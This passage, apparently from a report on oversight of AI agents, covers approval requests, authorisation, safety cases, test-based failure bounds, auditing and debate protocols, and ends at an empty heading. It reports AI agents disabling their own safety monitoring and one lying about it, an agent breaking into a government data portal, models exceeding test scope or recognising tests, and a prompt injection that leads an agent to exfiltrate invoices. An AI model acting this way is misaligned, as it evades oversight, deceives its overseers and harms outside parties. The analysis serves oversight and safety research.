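Changing the content of an agent's approval request looks more promising. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A malicious note in one document leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the user cannot tell from the request that anything is wrong.

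Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. They saw one of four versions:

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
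| The same information, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last version would show the user that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Whether this version improves on the log is uncertain because the study was small, but the benefit of more information is fairly clear. The extra information also doubles the time each decision takes, and people who answer dozens of requests a day may stop reading it. In ordinary use, far fewer than half of all requests are harmful, which gives people even less reason to stay alert.

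This suggests that agents should ask for approval less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes but only 3 percent of requests for individual permissions. Many plan rejections may reflect disagreements about how to do the work rather than safety concerns, but they show that people read the plans.

### Who must show that an action was authorised

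On October 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal agents had weakened the systems that monitor them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

The first agent had earlier been told not to send messages during a search of the workplace chat. It treated this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. The second agent was moving a program and removed the program's monitoring to match the version it was copying. It then falsely told the user that it had not removed it.

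OpenAI said its AI agents had disabled their own safety monitors. It said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

In both cases, someone could cite an instruction in the agent's defence. If the challenger had to prove that the agent lacked permission, the dispute could depend on whether anybody had told it to leave the monitoring alone. That would be unreasonable, because users cannot list everything an agent must not do. If the proponent instead has to show an instruction that covers the particular act, both defences fail quickly. An instruction to send no messages during a search does not cover security alerts.

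The more harm an action could do, the more specific the instruction behind it should be. "Tidy this folder" is enough to justify renaming a file, but not emptying the folder. An agent that needed explicit permission for every small step would be useless.

The company that runs the agent usually holds the records, which is another reason to make it prove authorisation. Hossain and colleagues propose a separate recorder that logs the agent's actual commands and their effects and ignores the agent's own account. A record that the user clicked "approve" is weaker evidence than it seems. In the group with standing rules in Yan's study, users had clicked "approve" for 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. The record should therefore include what the user saw, and the approval should cover only the exact action shown. If the recipient or the amount changes, the agent should have to ask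 again.

Permission must also come from someone entitled to give it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records. OpenAI's instructions could not have authorised the break-in, because only the Australian government could permit entry to its system.

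The government also could not challenge an action it did not know about. The breach happened on June 19. OpenAI had documented it by August 12, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, but did not notify the responsible agency until September 10, 83 days after the breach. An outsider can hardly bear the burden of refuting an agent's action if only the operator knows it happened.

Australia has since announced mandatory reporting of AI breaches, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the government plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". Mandatory reporting would put the first burden on the operator, but it would work only if the operator examined its agents' actions soon enough.

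### When nobody answers

OpenAI sent its notice to an inbox for security tips from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone at the agency read it. The agency's silence during that time did not mean it had no objection. An AI agent waiting for approval has the same difficulty interpreting silence, because it usually cannot tell whether a person has read its request.

Suppose an agent treats an hour's silence as consent, and its user sees only 30 percent of requests within an hour. Even if the user refuses every harmful request they see, the other 70 percent of harmful requests will go ahead. In effect, the agent needs approval only when its user is available to respond.

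Several systems avoid this by letting an unanswered request lapse. Claude Code ends the process if it reaches its limit on blocked actions while running without a screen where it could ask someone. The system that Hossain and colleagues tested also blocks an action if its records are too incomplete to show whether the action breaks the user's rules. For one agent, it reduced the share of harmful effects that went through from 43.3 to 5.0 percent, while slightly hindering legitimate work.

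Letting requests lapse can also do harm. Suppose a company's server is running out of space at 3 a.m. and its AI agent asks to delete old logs. If nobody answers, the server may fail. The company could give the agent standing permission in advance to move old logs to another disk, but not to delete them. The agent could then act at once on permission that somebody had actually given. For anything more drastic, it could contact a second person.

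It is more reasonable for an agent to proceed after silence if the person has definitely seen the request and can easily reverse the action. For example, an assistant could say it will file receipts at five o'clock unless its user objects, because the user can move them back. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so permission systems should not treat them as a lasting preference.

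### Defaults for four common actions

A small company that uses an agent for office work might adopt these rules:

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Default | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | No, but it does little harm if the contents stay private | Allow in the work folder; ask for confidential or personal files | Leave the file unread |
| Sending an email | No, once it has arrived | Write a draft and ask before sending | Keep the draft |
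| Deleting data | Only if there is a copy | Allow a move to a recovery folder; ask before permanent deletion | Keep the data |
| Paying an invoice | Sometimes, with difficulty | Ask, showing the supplier, amount, bank account and matching order | Do not pay; remind a second person before the due date |

Many practitioners already prefer something close to these defaults. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98.1 percent of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, but 61.7 percent would never let an agent see sensitive data. 69.2 percent were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 23.4 percent would never allow it.

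The rules also have to cover combinations of actions. Reading a confidential file and emailing a supplier may each be acceptable, but an agent that does both could send the supplier confidential information. An agent that has read such a file should say so when it asks to send an email, and show whether the message includes any of the file's contents.

Suppose the invoice is for $2,000, the late fee is $40, and the company cannot recover money it pays to a fraudster. By the earlier cost rule, the agent should pay on time without an answer only if the chance that the invoice is false is below about 2 percent. A new supplier's invoice may not meet that standard, but a monthly bill for the usual amount from a known supplier with an unchanged bank account probably does. The company could authorise such payments in advance. If the bank account has changed, someone should call the supplier on a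 number the company already had, because a false invoice may include a false phone number.

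## Claims that a system is safe or that work was done

An AI agent that reports fixing a bug or finishing an experiment is claiming that it did the work. The company that built the agent makes a much larger claim when it says that a model is safe to release, and an outside tester may respond that they found a fault. The evidence for these claims may be spread over millions of records, or may not exist yet.

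### What a safety case contains

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms must present one to a regulator. The regulator doesn't have to show that a platform is dangerous. If the argument has a serious gap, the operator must fill it before proceeding.

AI developers have started to write similar documents. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) considers whether models that Anthropic had already released might be *misaligned*, meaning that they act on goals their developers did not intend. It puts the risk that such actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released the report as practice for possible future obligations and published two reviews with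 it, one internal and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

The misalignment argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Others are that severe unknown misalignment is unlikely, that safeguards would probably limit the harm if it did exist, and that Anthropic has considered the right threats. Because the claims are numbered, a challenger can dispute one of them without answering the whole report.

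Doubts about the individual claims in a safety case add up. If a case needed eight independent claims to be true and each had a 95 percent chance, the chance that all eight were true would be about 66 percent. Anthropic's case is stronger than this because some claims back up others, so safeguards might prevent a catastrophe even if a model were misaligned. But this helps only if the claims don't fail together. A model that could tell when it was being watched might both pass the alignment tests and evade the monitoring.

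A safety case depends as much on the system's stated use as on the argument. Showing that a model is safe for answering schoolchildren's questions does little to show that the same model is safe when it has permission to run a hospital's computers.

### Whether the developer should bear the burden

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration says in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) that those who release AI systems should be responsible for proving that the systems work as claimed and are trustworthy. It quotes three advocacy groups that want companies to prove that their products are not harmful, instead of leaving regulators or injured users to prove that they are.

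The usual argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that the developer creates the risk, holds the evidence and gains from the release. Each premise supports a slightly different conclusion.

Creating a risk is a good reason to pay for checking it, particularly when the people at risk never agreed to it. A developer can reply that withholding a useful model also does harm, since the model might have found security flaws or helped doctors. This reply is strong if the two harms are about equal, but weak if releasing the model risks a catastrophe and withholding it means a few months' delay.

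Courts and the EU's disclosure rules treat holding evidence as a reason to be required to produce it. But that doesn't settle who should lose if the evidence is still inconclusive once everyone has seen it. A developer may also hold records without knowing what they contain. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic worsened one of its ratings for chemical and biological risk after finding a gap in a classifier that it had missed for eleven months.

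Some of the evidence needed to check these claims does not exist. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks companies and outside investigators most urgently need to produce far more concrete evidence, and that it is too early to talk of "auditing". If that is right, a duty to hand over existing files is not enough, and developers must also run experiments they would otherwise skip.

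A developer's gain from a release is a reason to distrust its own summary. Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, but readers could not tell how close that estimate was to two.

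Other parties also have financial interests. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance services. A financial interest is a reason for an independent check on any of these parties, not a special reason to presume against developers.

Together, the premises make a good case that developers should supply the evidence and pay for the examination. Whether a model should stay unreleased while doubt remains depends on how much harm each kind of error would do, as it does for a patch. Doubt should delay the release of a model that could help people attack power stations, but usually not the release of a tool that suggests recipes. NTIA itself considers it impractical to certify every AI system.

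### What a clean test can show

Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from tests in which nothing went wrong. Suppose a model fails at an unknown rate q and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on q is the rate at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives nq ≈ 3 when q is small, so the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, a failure rate of 1 in 100 is still plausible. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 clean trials. At that failure rate, a model used a million times a day would fail 100 times a day.

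A model that meets the target can still fail during testing. A model that fails on average once in 100,000 trials is ten times safer than the target requires, but it has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 30,000. With one failure, the upper bound on its failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so the developer would need roughly 47,000 trials in total, with no further failures.

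The trials must be independent. If a developer runs 300 scenarios 100 times each, and the model either always fails or never fails in a given scenario, the 30,000 trials provide only as much evidence as 300.

The tests must also resemble real use. Suppose they cover the situations that make up 99 percent of use, and the model fails 5 percent of the time in the other 1 percent. Its overall failure rate is then at least 5 in 10,000, five times the supposed bound of 1 in 10,000. More tests of the same kind would never reveal this.

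A model that recognises tests is a worse problem, because it could behave well in all of them. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the bound is invalid however large n is. Anthropic's report lists this problem among its limitations. It was also the main point on which METR (2026) disagreed in March with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

Searches of past records can have similar gaps. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 test transcripts in which the company believed Claude might have had internet access. The scan found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found that its search had missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. That set contained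 a fourth case, which Anthropic could not have found by reading the original 141,000 more carefully.

### If nobody can prove that a model is safe

An early version of SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, called for "reasonable assurance" of safety rather than proof. Critics objected that nobody can prove an AI system safe, which is true, just as nobody can prove that the software tool curl has no flaws. But a safety case has to show only that a system is safe enough.

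The objection is stronger when no available evidence could meet the standard, because the rule then amounts to a ban. A regulator that required a failure rate below one in a billion, and accepted only test results as evidence, would be requiring three billion trials without a failure. Even those wouldn't be enough if the model could recognise tests.

A ban may be the right policy for some systems. If wrongly releasing a system could kill millions of people and no evidence can bring the risk low enough, the cost rule favours rejection. But a government that wants a ban should announce and defend it, so that people can debate it and know what would end it. If the government wants developers to be able to pass, it should publish in advance what evidence would be enough, such as a set number of trials on tasks from real use and a month of attacks by an outside team.

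The cost of passing is also harder for small companies to bear. At $5 each, 30,000 trials cost $150,000, which is little to a large AI company but might otherwise pay for an engineer at a small one. NTIA records the objection that compulsory licensing would create a "regulatory moat" around established companies. OpenAI, one of those companies, told the agency that it supported licences for future generations of the most capable models. Limiting the duty to such models would spare most start-ups, which do not train them.

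Another commenter warned NTIA that licensing could delay even corrections to systems already in use. A regulator could avoid this by letting developers install urgent safety fixes immediately and justify them later.

A burden of proof also needs a consequence for failing to meet it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin about the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. Calvin says this version drops Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the changes as necessary for flexibility.

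If a company can go ahead with an inadequate safety case, it only has to publish an argument, and the burden of proof in the strict sense has moved to whoever wants the company to stop. This flexibility may still be sensible if less careful rivals would carry on anyway.

### When the reviewer agrees but the proof falls short

In October 2026 METR assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low, up from "very low" in its previous report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

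They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is a reason to tolerate the models Anthropic had in July, but it gives little support for tolerating the next ones. Agreement that depends on what models cannot do loses its basis as they improve, so a more capable model needs a new argument that it is safe.

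The review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight", and they had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. Anthropic did not use its power to redact the review or veto its publication, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but a company with a veto could suppress a harsher review without the public knowing.

In the spring, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's report. It agreed because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including its own test results.

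A judge who finds a party's evidence inadequate will normally rule against that party, even if the judge suspects its claim is true. METR is not a court and had good reason to use everything it knew, but a checker who fills the gaps in a developer's case takes on part of the developer's burden. If the checker just criticizes the evidence and accepts the conclusion, the developer has little reason to provide better evidence next time. A regulator could accept the conclusion for a few months and require the missing evidence before renewing its approval.

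In November, after getting much deeper access to Anthropic's records, METR published a further review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public could see little of the evidence behind METR's main findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to report that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence, and it listed what it could and could not discuss.

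Readers can at least see from that list where they have to trust METR. Cotra wants more, because outside scientists who can see the evidence can also judge whether the evaluator did a good job. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so other people's readings would have been especially useful.

### When a tester reports a fault

On August 4, 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of a cybersecurity exercise. The model was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

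AISI, the outsider here, held the evidence, so it was reasonable to expect AISI to produce it. AISI did not need many trials. If the model showed the behavior only once in 10,000 runs, the chance of seeing even one case in 43 runs would be 0.4 percent.

AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models. The nine runs therefore disprove a claim that the model stays within its instructions without those safeguards, though not a claim that the public version, which has them, is safe enough for ordinary users. Anthropic can fairly point out this difference, but it then has to show that the safeguards would have stopped these actions.

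Once a tester has shown what a model did, an innocent explanation is a new claim that needs its own evidence. In the four earlier incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected it to the real internet. According to Calvin's list of criticisms, Anthropic wrote to Congress that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later walked the letter back. The misconfiguration explains how Claude could reach real systems, but someone would have to study the transcripts to learn whether Claude had signs that the systems were real and carried on anyway.

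A tester's finding should also be open to scrutiny, because the tester may have misread a log or set up the exercise badly. But a provisional restriction on the model during the dispute is usually easier to reverse than harm to a stranger's computer.

### What the White House Accord asks of auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the accord includes a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators.

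The Accord had no deadlines at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the ones that the companies agreed in December:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
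| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

None of these commitments sets a standard of proof. A company can meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract, since the auditor has no deadline to finish. The commitments also don't specify how sure the auditor must be that a model is safe, or what happens to the model if the auditor is not satisfied. They are voluntary, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding.

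An auditor could therefore honestly report that a company follows its own standards without judging whether those standards are high enough. METR's October review shows why a published verdict should separate whether the reviewer thinks the risk is low from whether the company has shown that it is, since the answers can differ.

The auditor's access matters as much as its conclusion. Anthropic says that it has started to give a METR team access like its employees have, and that evaluators should have expertise and hold no equity in the company they assess. The other five companies could meet the December deadline with much less. A minimum standard might require each auditor to state what it asked to see, what the company refused to show it, and which of its conclusions would change if the missing evidence turned out to be unfavorable.

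### Proof withheld from the public

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they say they promptly told the US government and have restricted access to the findings. They name no algorithm and are not publishing their methods, which could help attackers.

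The public therefore cannot check the claim. The US government has been told more, and the companies say its December 2 announcement about the security of current cryptography referred to these discoveries.

The government's announcement is stronger evidence than a second statement from the companies would be, because the government employs people who can judge the mathematics and would embarrass itself by acting on a false result. Still, outsiders don't know what evidence the government saw or how thoroughly it checked, and it had been consulting with the companies on what to disclose and when. Intelligence agencies can also have their own reasons to reveal or hide a weakness.

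A company that can break an encryption algorithm can sometimes prove it without revealing its method. An outsider encrypts a long random message, and the company sends back the original, which it could not have guessed. But the challenge would reveal which algorithm is weak, and it would fail if the weakness only shortened an attack from, say, a billion years to a million.

How much proof people need depends on what the companies want them to do. The statement urges a faster move to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. The US government was already calling for that move, so acting on a false claim would mostly mean spending money early, while ignoring a true one could expose secrets. People therefore need little proof before acting. The companies have also brought forward their own switch by several years, to the first half of 2027, which is some evidence that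 they believe their claim.

The assurance that the encryption flaws found by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are not an immediate threat to the public needs stricter proof, because people may rely on it to delay acting. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three US agencies found no immediate and widespread threat, while a notice from the National Security Agency alone described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both could be true, since a significant threat may be some years away. But someone who runs a hospital's network cannot tell from these statements how long it is safe to wait.

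### What agents report about their own work

An agent can misreport its own work. One of OpenAI's agents, for example, removed a program's monitoring and then denied it. Suppose a company asks an agent to find a better way to train its models, and the agent reports that its method is 5 percent better than the old one. If people had already solved the same problem, the company could compare the agent's method with theirs. For an unsolved problem, the company usually has only the agent's report and whatever files the agent leaves behind.

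Accepting an agent's report of its own work until someone refutes it is risky, because only the agent has information about which experiments it ran, and others have little reason to check.

A report can mislead even if every number in it is correct. Suppose an agent tries 20 useless methods, and each has a 5 percent chance of looking like a real improvement by luck. There is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. If the agent reports only that one, readers will probably take it for a real improvement. Repeating just the winning experiment on new data, rather than all 20, would expose most of these flukes, since a useless method would pass again only 5 percent of the time.

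The agent should therefore supply evidence that suits the kind of report:

| What the agent reports | What to ask for | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "All the tests passed" | A log from the program that ran them, or a fresh run | The tests may be too easy |
| "The new method is 5 percent better" | Every experiment, including failures, and a repeat on new data | The gain may not appear on other tasks |
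| "I read 400 contracts and found no problems" | A record of the files it opened, and its results on contracts with planted problems | It may miss kinds of problem that nobody planted |

As with records of what an agent was authorised to do, these logs should come from outside the agent.

Safety claims increasingly depend on such reports. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

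Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but four is a small number. A search that caught only 47 percent of such incidents would have a 5 percent chance of catching all four. All four also came from tests built by the same outside company, so they may resemble each other more than they resemble any incidents the search missed. Anthropic could better measure how many incidents the search catches by planting realistic fake ones among the transcripts. If it planted 59 and the search found every one, it could be 95 percent confident that the search catches at least 95 percent of incidents like them.

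## Debate between models when neither side can settle the question

Nobody can read 481 million transcripts, but a person could ask a second model to check the first model's work for faults. The second model may also be wrong, so the person still has to decide which one to believe. Debate is a proposed way to make that decision manageable. Two models argue against each other, and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner.

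*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a basic game in which two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train models to win these debates, and a trained model could later answer questions without debating. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

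### How a debate narrows

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model that has written a large pull request. A second model reviews it and claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding model traces the function step by step and argues that the value is right. The reviewing model disputes one step, a call to a library, and says the library doesn't behave that way. The coding model cites the library's documentation. The reviewing model replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge can now look up which version production runs without having read the pull request.

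A debate can quickly narrow a huge argument to a single step. If every claim splits into ten parts, four choices are enough to pick out one step from 10,000. Irving and colleagues show that, in theory, a judge who can make only quick checks could use debate to answer far larger questions, such as who would win a Go game of limited length with perfect play. Their proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can always tell which part of the opponent's argument contains the lie.

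### What silence is worth

The judge in the pull-request debate rules on the whole change after checking one version number. To do that, the judge has to presume something about all the code the reviewing model didn't criticise.

Irving and colleagues presume that unchallenged claims are true. They built a website where two people see a picture of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is in front of a judge who can't see it. Each debater may reveal one pixel. If Alice says that a pixel is green and Bob knows this is false, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't, he concedes that she is right. Under their rules, one exposed flaw is also enough to defeat an opponent who made several points. A debater who says that nobody can know the answer has to argue for that too, since otherwise every debate could end without an answer.

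In a debate between models, accepting each statement unless the opponent refutes it is only as reliable as the opponent's ability to expose false claims. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and the opponent never defeats a true claim. If the opponent would expose a false claim 90 percent of the time, its failure to refute the claim raises the chance that the claim is true from 50 to 91 percent. If it would expose a false claim only 0.5 percent of the time, the chance rises to 50.1 percent.

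Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate with human debaters and judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges answered questions about science fiction stories they hadn't read. Two debaters who had the story, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, could quote short passages. The judges were right 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent when they heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The lone advisers quoted more of the story in each round than the two debaters combined. Michael and colleagues suspect that debaters needed less evidence because an opponent's failure to refute a claim counted in the claim's favour.

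Some judges also went wrong because debaters left things unsaid. In 46 percent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 25 percent of them, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Nobody should presume an unanswered claim is true if the other side had no time to answer it.

A more cautious judge can demand positive proof. Michael and colleagues suggest this as a fallback for confusing debates but note that it gives up some of the original method's power. The coding model would have to prove that every function works, and the judge would have to follow the proof, work that debate was supposed to save.

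### A flaw that neither side can find

*Debate update* describes a 2020 project in which Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems. A dishonest debater could often produce a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step contained the error. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

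For example, a quick test can show that a large number has factors without revealing them. If a dishonest debater splits the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor, the honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But finding out which one could require factoring the number, which is impractical for the product of two large primes. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might learn to distrust this kind of argument. They were more worried about the physics arguments, which they could not tell apart from honest ones.

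Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps, its conclusion depends on all of them, and exactly one is wrong. The judge has time to check 50 steps chosen at random. That gives a 0.5 percent chance of finding the flaw, so a judge who follows the rule "accept unless refuted" will accept the false argument 99.5 percent of the time. The judge would need to check 9,500 steps to have a 95 percent chance of finding the flaw.

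Suppose that another argument is just as long and every step is right. The opponent insists that there is a flaw but can't say where. The judge checks 50 steps and finds nothing wrong, as nearly always happens with the false argument too. The rule "reject unless fully verified" would reject this honest argument because 9,950 steps remain unchecked. The judge could still choose a default from the base rate and the harm each kind of error would do, but would have learned almost nothing from the debate.

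Random checks are much more useful if an argument can survive a few mistakes. If the conclusion fails only when at least 1,000 of an argument's 10,000 steps are wrong, 50 checks have about a 99.5 percent chance of finding a wrong step in a failed argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust long arguments only if they are robust in this way or small enough to search. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument behind them. Experts often know things from long experience and may be unable to explain their reasons in steps a layperson could check.

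### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an earlier solution, *doubly-efficient debate*, which some of them published in 2024. It requires the debaters to write out the entire argument in enough detail for a person to judge any part of it. An honest debater with limited computing power can then always win. In the pull-request example, the coding model would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

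Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that such a protocol can leave the human judge only one question to answer. But the computing work grows with the size of the full argument. If every claim splits into ten parts and the argument is 12 levels deep, there are a trillion steps to write out. The protocol is practical for modest arguments, but it loses the main advantage of narrowing a debate, which is that nobody has to spell out the undisputed parts.

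### How prover–estimator debate works

*Prover–estimator debate* keeps the narrowing but changes what each side has to show. The prover is the proponent, and the estimator assigns probabilities without having to say where the flaw is. In the version of July 2026, a debate proceeds as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim in dispute is true.
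2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, about right or too low, and splits the claim into subclaims that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the two repeat steps 2 and 3 with it.
5. At the last level, the judge checks the chosen subclaim directly.

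The prover scores by correctly saying whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. Suppose the estimator gives a claim a 20 percent chance of being true and the prover says this is too low. If the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims then imply 80 percent for the original claim, the prover gains in proportion to the 60-point difference. If the prover had said "too high", it would have lost the same amount. At the last level, the estimator's probability is compared with the judge's answer. If the estimator said 70 percent, the prover said "too low" and the judge finds the subclaim true, the prover gains in proportion to the 30-point difference.

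The stakes rise at each level, so an honest prover can make up for earlier losses when the estimator finally contradicts itself or the judge. The prover can also receive a small reward at the start, and is more likely to get it if the estimator's first probability favours the prover's answer.

The earlier false argument with 10,000 steps can be arranged in four levels, with each claim split into ten subclaims. The estimator can detect that one of the first ten subclaims is false but not which one, so it can give each a 90 percent chance of being true and give zero probability to all ten being true. The prover must now show that one of these probabilities is wrong, but it can't locate the flaw either. Whichever subclaim it picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only ten points.

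After four levels, the estimator gives the chosen step a 99.99 percent chance of being true. The judge checks it and almost certainly finds it true, and the prover gains almost nothing. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins. The prover bears the burden of proof throughout, and the estimator can meet its own obligation by stating its uncertainty honestly.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to code review. Reviewers find it hard to spot bugs by reading, but they can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. An honest prover can supply enough tests to show that the code probably works, even if the estimator doubts any single one. Maintainers who ask contributors for tests already divide the work in roughly this way. If the code fails in a way neither model can identify, the estimator can give low probabilities to the prover's claims, and the prover can't show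 that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

### Completeness and soundness

The protocol has two guarantees. Let d be the number of levels, and let ρ measure how easily small errors in the subclaims can change the conclusion.

*Completeness* means that a true claim can win when someone argues it honestly. If the prover knows the right answer to every subclaim it raises, and its argument is stable enough, its expected score is at least

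1 / ρ^(d+1)

whatever the estimator does. With ρ = 4 and four levels, this is 1/1,024, or about 0.001.

*Soundness* means that false claims do not win, except with small probability. Here the guarantee is about averages. If the prover gives the right answer to a share s of the questions, some estimator can hold its average score to at most

s / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η (eta) is a margin that shrinks as the estimator does more computing. A prover that is right 60 percent of the time would average at most about 0.0006 plus η. This holds even if the prover's arguments are obfuscated and unstable. A developer can therefore look at the prover's average score to see whether training has worked, but the score from one debate does not establish whether that particular answer is right.

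The margin η has to be well below 0.001 to be useful in this example. The proof's bound on the estimator's work is proportional to 1/η², so cutting the margin to a tenth raises the bound a hundredfold. The bound also grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim per level, and for ten subclaims that part of the formula multiplies it by about a billion. This is an upper limit, so an estimator might need much less work in practice, but the guarantee is practical only if each claim splits into a few subclaims.

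The proof constructs the estimator from correct answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter. It shows that a good estimator exists, but training has to find one another way.

### When small errors change the conclusion

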